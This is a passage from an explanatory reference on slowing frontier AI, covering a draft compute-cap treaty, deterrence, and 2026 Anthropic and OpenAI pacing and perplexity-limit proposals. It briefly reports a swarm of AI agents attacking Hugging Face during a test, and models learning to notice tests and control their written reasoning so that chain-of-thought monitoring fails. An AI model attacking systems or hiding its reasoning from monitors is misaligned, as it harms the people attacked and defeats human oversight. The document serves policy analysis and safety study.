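- Above 10^24, training is illegal, apart from exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving vehicles.
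- Further training of a model that predates the treaty is illegal above 10^23.

The cap is a hundredth of the threshold in SB 53. It is also below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the cap, and people could keep using them. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. Nobody knows what scale is dangerous either, so they set the cap low to leave a margin of safety. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the great powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

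To make the cap enforceable, the draft would control chips. It measures computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip that does about 10^15 operations a second. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction. Private owners could keep their data centres, but those with small clusters might have to move the chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

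New chips would be registered at the factory. This part looks fairly practical, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips used in AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors would also have to cover China's own emerging supply chain.

The limit of 16 chips leaves room for hobbyists, but it must also keep them far from the cap. Suppose someone runs 16 unregistered H100s at 40% of full speed:

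*time to the cap = 10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years*

Scher and colleagues estimate only two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that roughly doubles the chip's speed. Their figure is safer for a treaty, since anyone cheating would use the fastest option. The same cluster would reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in one to two and a half weeks, depending on the assumptions. Ten such clusters working together could reach the cap in ten weeks to six months. The draft forbids that, but ten small clusters in separate buildings would be much harder to find than one large one.

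### Better algorithms, and why the draft bans research

Even if everyone obeyed it, a fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a historical gain in efficiency of about threefold a year, so:

*effective compute after t years = actual compute × 3^t*

After two years, 10^24 operations would achieve what took 9 × 10^24 when the treaty began. After a little over four years they would achieve what took 10^26, and the cap would permit models as good as those it was meant to prevent. To offset these gains, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10^23 operations after two years, and the limit on unregistered clusters from 16 chips to two. A year later the limit would be less than one chip, and inspectors would have to start inspecting ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

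Threefold is also only an average. The transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the operations needed about sevenfold by itself. A treaty's managers could plan for a steady decline, but a drop that large could come before they had adjusted the limits.

The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into methods for training across many small sites and into better AI chips. It would ban funding, teaching or publishing research on the prohibited list. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now, and put auditors inside high-risk organisations.

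Whether this is practical depends on how many people it would affect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. That is few enough to keep track of, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any one of them could develop a new idea with a modest computer. The law is also uncertain. Since 1946, the United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. A 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have settled whether that is constitutional, but the government dropped it.

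This seems to me the draft's least secure part, and the rest depends on it: if the research ban leaked even half of the usual progress, effective compute would still grow by about 70% a year. <br>

### The governing body and its powers

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Both would have to approve any action, and either could veto the work of a technical body that handles the register, the inspectors and the list of approved techniques. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately, but the change would need the council's agreement to last more than 30 days. This power would give the treaty some of the speed that nuclear inspection lacked after 1991.

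A country that suspected another of breaking the treaty could ask for an explanation, due within five days, and then for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these visits a year. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". These could include disabling data centres, which is one reason the draft would require chips to be gathered in known places. Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines to make them, and would face the same pressure if they tried to build superintelligence.

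The council's rules have a serious gap because a challenge inspection needs consensus, which lets either of the two countries most capable of cheating block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by giving the United States and China all of the technical body's information and letting each run its own verification. Either could then conclude that the other was cheating, but would have to act on that outside the council.

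### How inspectors would check

No single method would catch every kind of cheating, so verification proposals combine several. The table lists five and the current state of each.

| Method | What it would catch | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Large undeclared clusters, and new chips that go missing | Usable now for large sites; Scher and colleagues are unsure at 1,000 chips and expect difficulty below 100 |
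| On-site inspection | Equipment that differs from the declaration | Routine in nuclear and chemical plants; AI sites would need agreed rules of access |
| Workload checks | Forbidden training disguised as permitted work | Crude measurements are possible now; secure versions need research |
| Intelligence | Secret sites and purchases | In use by states, with unequal reach |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Governments could set up channels now; protection from one's own state would need new law |

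Chip accounting is harder for small clusters because they use little power. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity companies will detect that. Sixteen H100s, the draft's threshold, need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. This threshold is well below the size that Scher and colleagues are confident anyone could find from outside, and for small clusters they rely on sales records, police work and informers.

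Workload checks are the least mature. Training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could make large-scale training impractical by installing slow cables. This would work only while the algorithms stay the same, which is another reason for the draft's ban on research into training across scattered sites.

Another method requires the operator to keep a tamper-proof log of what each group of chips did. Inspectors then rerun randomly chosen pieces of the work on a trusted machine. If 1% of the log is false and they rerun 300 pieces, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece (1 − 0.99^300). Small rounding differences between machines make the results harder to compare, and the log does not cover chips that the operator never declared.

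Eventually the chips could do some of this themselves, by recording their own use or being unable to run without a valid licence. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years of research to develop versions that a determined government couldn't secretly defeat. They saw little progress in the year after that estimate appeared. Until such chips exist, they want inspectors to be on site continuously and any chips that can't be adequately monitored to be switched off.

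Mauricio Baker and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a July 2025 report on verifying international agreements on AI. They described six largely independent layers: security features inside the chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They thought states could eventually verify rules this way, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test some of the technology. Their rules concerned projects with thousands of high-end chips, which are far easier to detect than a cluster of 17.

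The case for combining several detection methods is partly arithmetic. If five independent methods each had only a 40% chance of detecting a secret project, at least one would detect it about 92% of the time. In practice the methods aren't independent, because a government that hides a project from satellites will also watch its staff. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Their argument is most plausible for companies that operate openly.

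### Objections and replies

The usual objection is that someone will cheat in secret. The draft treaty has a reasonable answer for large projects, since a hidden data centre would have to stay off the register, avoid detection by satellite, conceal its electricity use and rely on every worker not to report it. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, and that delay would make them more likely.

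Open withdrawal worries me more than secrecy, because the draft lets countries keep their chips. A government that left the treaty with 100,000 H100s at one site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. By the draft's estimate, destroying the chips and the chip factories would lengthen that to perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues decided against this to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and they rely on other countries to react in time.

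Companies would object to showing their training code to inspectors from a rival power. The draft would limit inspectors to supervised viewing and bar them from taking away data or storage devices. The cap also reduces the problem, because there would be no new frontier training to spy on, and the runs open to inspection would use only approved methods. But the inspected buildings would still hold the weights of the best existing models, along with military and intelligence computing. The draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though Scher and colleagues recognise that unequal treatment could look unfair. A government would probably declare as many sites sensitive as it could.

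Under the treaty, existing models and narrow applications would remain, but the world would give up, perhaps for decades, whatever better general models might have done for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Somebody who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who expects companies to solve the safety problem as they go, could reasonably reject the treaty. Scher and colleagues think a shorter pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be enough. They are also not persuaded by the idea of using AI to speed up the safety research, since the AI would have to be trustworthy first.

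A treaty of this kind would also concentrate power in two governments, which would control most of the world's AI computing, track researchers' jobs and decide who got an exemption from the cap. According to the draft's commentary, the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. That comparison is fair for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting certain surveillance to prevent a speculative danger. Each government's veto over the other would give the two of them some protection, but would protect everybody else much less.

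The draft mostly restricts training and lets existing models run, because Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 couldn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence. They warned that AI able to automate much of AI development would require more invasive controls, on running models as well as training them. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. That falls short of full automation, but a treaty signed now would probably need at least some of those controls.

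The main obstacle is that the United States and China, the two necessary signatories, don't want the treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as political support grows. They estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years.

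### Deterrence instead of a treaty

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a strategy that doesn't need a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state on the verge of superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They could begin with spying, then use covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, then openly attack power supplies and cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none should try for a decisive lead. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in this position.

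Under the strategy, governments would also keep chips and model weights away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and would compete by ordinary means, such as making more chips at home. Development could continue as long as no rival felt its survival was threatened, so fewer benefits would be lost than under the MIRI draft. Foreign inspectors would have no right to see a company's code.

Deterrence works best when both sides know what will provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is hard to mistake, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look much like one that leads to a slightly better chatbot. A government might act too late if it waited for certainty, or bomb a harmless data centre in a nuclear-armed country if it acted on suspicion. Sabotage would also become harder if developers spread their computing over more sites or needed less of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest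 that governments agree on what each level of escalation means, make their projects more transparent and build data centres away from cities.

The treaty and deterrence approaches overlap. Hendrycks also signed the call for red lines, and the MIRI draft relies on the threat of force against a country that persists in cheating. Both approaches need good intelligence about where the chips are. The treaty's advantage is that it would set limits in advance and give a government that complied a way to prove it. Under deterrence alone, a government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to devise its own inspections and persuade those rivals to believe them.

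## The plans Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026

Bans and treaties require government support. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and its title became a common name for the milder aim of continuing to build more capable AI, but more slowly. The letter was only a proposal, because employees can't bind their employers. By the end of November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had both published plans for slowing down, and each company had accepted some delay of its own.

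### Amodei's three steps and the embedded evaluators

Amodei (2026) linked to the letter in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and adopted the letter's title as his goal. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense when people first suggested it in 2023. Models then weren't capable of serious deception or of acting coherently in the world, he argued, so developers would have learned little about alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions) from the extra time.

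Two things had changed his mind. Since roughly the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that even one or two extra years, if developers spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

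1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems and staff, much like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

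Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

Embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training methods as well as finished models. Ordinary outside testers usually receive a model shortly before release and see only how it behaves. An embedded evaluator could also learn that a team had skipped a test or that a training run had started early. Without embedded evaluators, outsiders would have to rely on a company's own account of any delay, which is why Amodei called this step the key to verifying the others.

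Amodei compared the evaluators he suggested, such as METR, to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. Those supervisors work for the state and have legal powers, and the bank can't make them leave. But the evaluators are private organisations that enter because the company invites them.

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. That finding is unflattering for a company that worries about acceleration, and outsiders could hardly have obtained it without such access. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Thezvi concludes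 that Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in but have not given them truly employee-like access, largely to protect trade secrets.

### What Amodei asks of Congress

Anthropic had already called for binding rules in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework that would cover developers who train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. That compute threshold is a tenth of California's. Qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Companies would report serious incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months. A government agency could block or withdraw a model.

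On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added limits on the speed of development. He set out five principles for a federal law, which he called an early outline:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents publicly, but could share the most sensitive material with evaluators or regulators only.
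2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and try to steal the weights and algorithmic secrets. The government could block a release, or even internal training, after a defined administrative process.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* The law would require what Anthropic had volunteered in September.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
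5. *Pacing.* The government could block the training or deployment of models that pass set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

These details come mostly from Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece with a useful summary, and from WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The waiting period is the newest part. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that an agency could extend it, and that Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. At Anthropic, a new model already helps researchers build the next one. If each model is better at this work than the last, the cycle keeps getting shorter, and people have less time to study a model before it helps build the next one. The waiting period would set a minimum length for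 part of the cycle, however fast the rest becomes.

How much the wait would slow a company depends on how often it finishes a model. If it finished one every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave 30 days in each cycle to use the newest model in capabilities research. Researchers could still use the previous model during the wait, so the cycle would slow but not stop. A law would also have to specify whether copies saved partway through training count as new models. If they didn't, a company could use a nearly finished copy in this research and begin the wait later.

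Risk assessments are easier to write into law but easier to weaken. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. The power to block training would make the assessments matter more, provided an agency had the staff to read them and contest a company's conclusions.

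Amodei also asks Congress to let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with that law. But Anthropic had circulated a different draft bill on Capitol Hill, which leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The danger had to be imminent and as large as the catastrophic risks defined in SB 53. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise the language on state laws. The November essay names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit, so the text Anthropic's lobbyists support when Congress begins to negotiate will show which version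 the company prefers.

The remaining requests concern China. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists a block on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, an end to remote access from China to data centres, better protection of model weights, and stricter measures against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. These measures are meant to make up for the delays. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most. If each waiting period set American developers back the full 90 days, two of them would use up a six-month lead. The actual setback would be smaller because work would continue during the wait, but repeated delays would still require a lasting lead. The measures are also in some tension with his third step, since the United States would be asking China to cooperate on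 safety while trying to keep it behind.

### What Anthropic did without waiting for a law

Anthropic itself adopted weaker versions of several of these steps. It began to assess the risks of training models and using them internally. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will now wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety, security and alignment work immediately. In the 120-day example, that leaves 106 days of each cycle for capabilities research, so the wait would slow it only slightly. The main benefit may be that evaluators get two weeks to examine a model before it starts to influence the next one.

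Anthropic also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment, and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. InfoCom adds that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were to follow. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

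The 14-day wait has mixed results on the five questions for judging commitments at the beginning of this reference. It is specific and has a clear starting point, but Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches also notes that the essay names nobody who will check the wait or publish a record of it. Embedded evaluators could do this if Anthropic gave them the logs.

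The six-week delay is harder to check, because outsiders never saw the original date and may not learn the new one. Anthropic had mentioned it before the essay, in the 26 October prospectus for its 19 November stock market listing. The prospectus said the company had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new base model by more than a month. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, so this is decent evidence that the delay was real. It also shows that the delay was a month old when Amodei announced it alongside his proposals. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the prospectus added that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", which more or less told investors to treat the call as a proposal to others.

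### OpenAI's proposed measure

Amodei leaves it to an agency to decide which capabilities should trigger a block. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a specific measure in the company's 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based partly on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that really did come next:

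*perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n)*

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, and exp(1.04) is about 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

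OpenAI publishes the average before the last step, which is called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. The text in the example would score 1.04 on that scale. The table converts some published figures by assuming, as is usual, that they are natural logarithms. Microsoft measured its own model on OpenAI's test set.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
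| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | Close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| An OpenAI model used for mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open problems |
| A range OpenAI expects to reach | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

These small numerical differences separate the original ChatGPT from a system that solves research problems in mathematics. Pachocki says that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks that by 2027 AI could quickly find many improvements in pre-training, and that methods for monitoring AI probably won't advance as fast.

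Pachocki therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Such monitoring is becoming less reliable as models get better at noticing tests and controlling what they write. He did not give a number for the limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) stresses that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress and not the limit he wants.

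Better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute because they let developers train more capable models with the same compute, which is why the draft treaty in the previous section would restrict research as well. A perplexity limit has the clear advantage that it would still constrain at least some of those models, because algorithms that improve a model also make it better at predicting text. Developers can also forecast perplexity quite well before a large training run. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described predicting the model's final loss from runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute.

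### Why the scores are hard to compare

OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code. Code is more predictable than poetry, so a score on one is a poor guide to a score on the other, and a model trained on more code would do better on this test without being more intelligent in general. Pachocki notes that GPT-2 and GPT-3 would score misleadingly low on it because of their training data.

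Companies also divide text into tokens differently. The model gave the four-token text above a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 1 in 64. Another company's model might divide the same text into two longer tokens and give each a probability of 1 in 8, which also comes to 1 in 64. The two models predict the text equally well, but the second has a perplexity of 8 instead of 2.83.

Microsoft avoided both problems because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use its test set. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this a special case and suggested that developers may need to report bits per byte. A probability of 1 in 64 corresponds to six bits, so if the text is 12 bytes long, both models score 0.5 bits per byte however they split it into tokens. Developers would still need a common test set, and somebody would have to keep it secret, because a model trained on the answers would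 get a very good score.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it mostly reflects pre-training. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering the base model's perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, as thezvi reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from one larger model, came from later training and from reasoning. A limit based only on perplexity would have allowed all of it. Pachocki acknowledges this problem and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, but those bring back the disputes over which tests to use.

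No model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60 on this test, an improvement from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error, and a further improvement of 0.05 would remove half of what was left. An improvement of the same size would remove a larger share of the remaining avoidable error as models approached the lowest possible score, so regulators couldn't just space their limits evenly.

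Some of the apparent trend may also come from the way OpenAI measured it. Thezvi reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the measurement method of producing the graph's shape, though thezvi doubts it. OpenAI says that it had little held-out data to test on. In PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind add that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate. Publishing the scores was still worthwhile, because a series of scores for one company's models, measured in the same way, can reveal a sudden acceleration even if nobody can compare it with another company's. OpenAI also gave competitors useful information by releasing the series.

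### Limits on intelligence relative to people

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the idea company policy. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes two principles for common standards. There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, though these can change over time, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main question should be whether people can still monitor the model.

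The requirement for safeguards resembles Amodei's fifth principle. The limit relative to people goes further, because Altman and Brockman would apply it even to a perfectly aligned system. They argue that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. If a trustworthy AI recommended a policy for reasons no person could follow, people could accept or reject the advice, but they couldn't really judge it. After enough such decisions, they would be in charge only formally. OpenAI would relax the limit as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow.

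Perplexity can't measure this gap directly. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which are not superintelligent. No perplexity score therefore marks human-level intelligence, and OpenAI would need another test to say how far ahead of people a model is. In the X post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

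Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make this commitment. It would be very hard to catch anyone breaking it, because OpenAI doesn't say how an outsider could tell that control was slipping, and a company that wants to continue can nearly always believe that it is still in control. Publishing the perplexity scores was a smaller step, but anyone can check whether OpenAI keeps publishing them.

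### Why neither company wants to slow down alone

Both companies ask for common rules partly because whoever shows restraint first is at a disadvantage. A simple game illustrates this. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers represent how good the result is for each company.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
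| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company can race even if it honestly says it would prefer everyone to slow down.

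Suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on a company it catches racing, and catches it with probability *p*. Racing then earns an average of 4 − 2*p* against a rival that slows down and 1 − 2*p* against one that races, while slowing down earns 3 and 0 in the same two cases. Slowing down is better in both cases only if 2*p* is more than 1, so the regulator must be more likely than not to catch a company that races. More generally, the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed 1. A penalty of 4 would work with any chance above one in four, but a penalty below 1 would never be enough.

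Amodei's legislation would raise the chance of detection through embedded evaluators and create a severe penalty through the power to block a model. OpenAI's common measure would help with detection but doesn't include a penalty. In its November post, OpenAI complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The players in this game face the same uncertainty.

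Companies also face this choice more than once, which can make cooperation possible without a regulator. Suppose there is a chance *d* after each round that the game continues, and that each company slows down until the other races, then races forever. Always slowing down earns 3 ÷ (1 − *d*) in total, while racing at once earns 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*). Slowing down earns more if *d* is above one third. But a company that thinks its next breakthrough will settle the contest expects no later rounds, so *d* is close to zero. The approach of recursive self-improvement makes a slowdown more urgent, but it could therefore also make an informal one harder to maintain.

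The game leaves out some reasons for restraint. Amodei's "race to the top" is the idea that safe practices attract good employees and customers, which pushes rivals to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If slowing down brought a benefit worth more than 1 in the game, both companies would slow down even without a penalty. This might explain why both accepted some delay in 2026. Thezvi replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also encourages the race to superintelligence. Winning alone would also no longer be worth 4 if executives believed that racing might kill them along with everyone else.

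### Where the other developers stand

Microsoft's position is closest to OpenAI's. Suleyman said Microsoft fully supported publishing perplexity scores, and the company promised to share its own progress in pre-training. As of late November, thezvi was still asking Google and Anthropic to publish comparable figures. Anthropic may have had a legal reason to wait, because American securities rules restrict what it can say after its stock market listing, until 14 December.

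Google's best-known proposal is the standards body that Demis Hassabis promoted in the summer. Its product releases show little sign of slowing. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. A company can release models quickly and still support a law that would slow everyone, as the game suggests, but it is reasonable to ask what delay Google itself has accepted.

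The positions of Meta and xAI are less clear. Both signed the voluntary White House accord of September, which calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it went beyond the law, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as more detailed and explicit than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, and doesn't mention a plan from Meta.

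The next table compares the most developed proposals with what Anthropic has done by itself.

| Plan | Measure | Limit | Enforcer | Legal force | Role for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposals | Capability thresholds that an agency would set; days since training | A wait of 60–90 days; no training or deployment past a threshold without matching safeguards | A government agency, with licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Binding if Congress passes a law | Safety talks, alongside stricter export controls |
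| Anthropic's own measures | Days | A wait of 14 days; pre-training at least six weeks later | Anthropic | None for the wait; securities law covers statements to investors | None |
| OpenAI's November proposals | Perplexity and other evaluations | No figure yet | None named | None | Not mentioned |
| Hassabis's standards body | Tests by independent experts | Review of up to 30 days before release | An industry-funded body | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the United States | Undecided; the body might become international |

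Only Anthropic's plan would directly limit how a company uses a model before releasing it. A review before release wouldn't slow recursive self-improvement much, because the new model could help build its successor during the review. OpenAI's thresholds could slow recursive self-improvement if the eventual standard covers training and internal use.

### Who would gain, and who would enforce

Many critics think these plans mainly serve the companies that wrote them. Hot Air claims that Amodei's system would depend on a network of evaluators and safety organisations with close ties to Anthropic, its founders and its investors. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, who objects that the established companies would write the rules and shut others out. He adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials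 who could switch it off.

The point about market position has some merit. Waiting 90 days hurts a company with many products and a large lead less than it hurts a newcomer trying to catch up. Companies well below the frontier would be exempt, but a rival that reached it would immediately have to pay for testing and evaluators. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI, though Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day.

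On the other hand, a company that wanted the law to protect it would be unlikely to ask to remain liable after complying, or to let states impose stricter rules. That defence is weaker because the leaked October draft would have overridden some state laws. The government could address the worry about friendly evaluators in a fairly ordinary way, by licensing them, assigning them to companies and publishing their financial ties. Amodei's proposal includes licences for outside testers, but Congress would have to require the other two measures.

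Antitrust law could also stop the companies from slowing down together. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to delay better products could look like one. Good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety, because competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

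This is a good reason for a law, since companies that obey a waiting period required by law haven't conspired to create one. They can lawfully lobby for the law together, and each can delay its own models in the meantime. Pachocki's plan seems legally riskier because he wants developers to commit jointly to not crossing a limit. A technical standard for measuring models would carry less legal risk than a promise not to build better ones, but it wouldn't restrain anyone.

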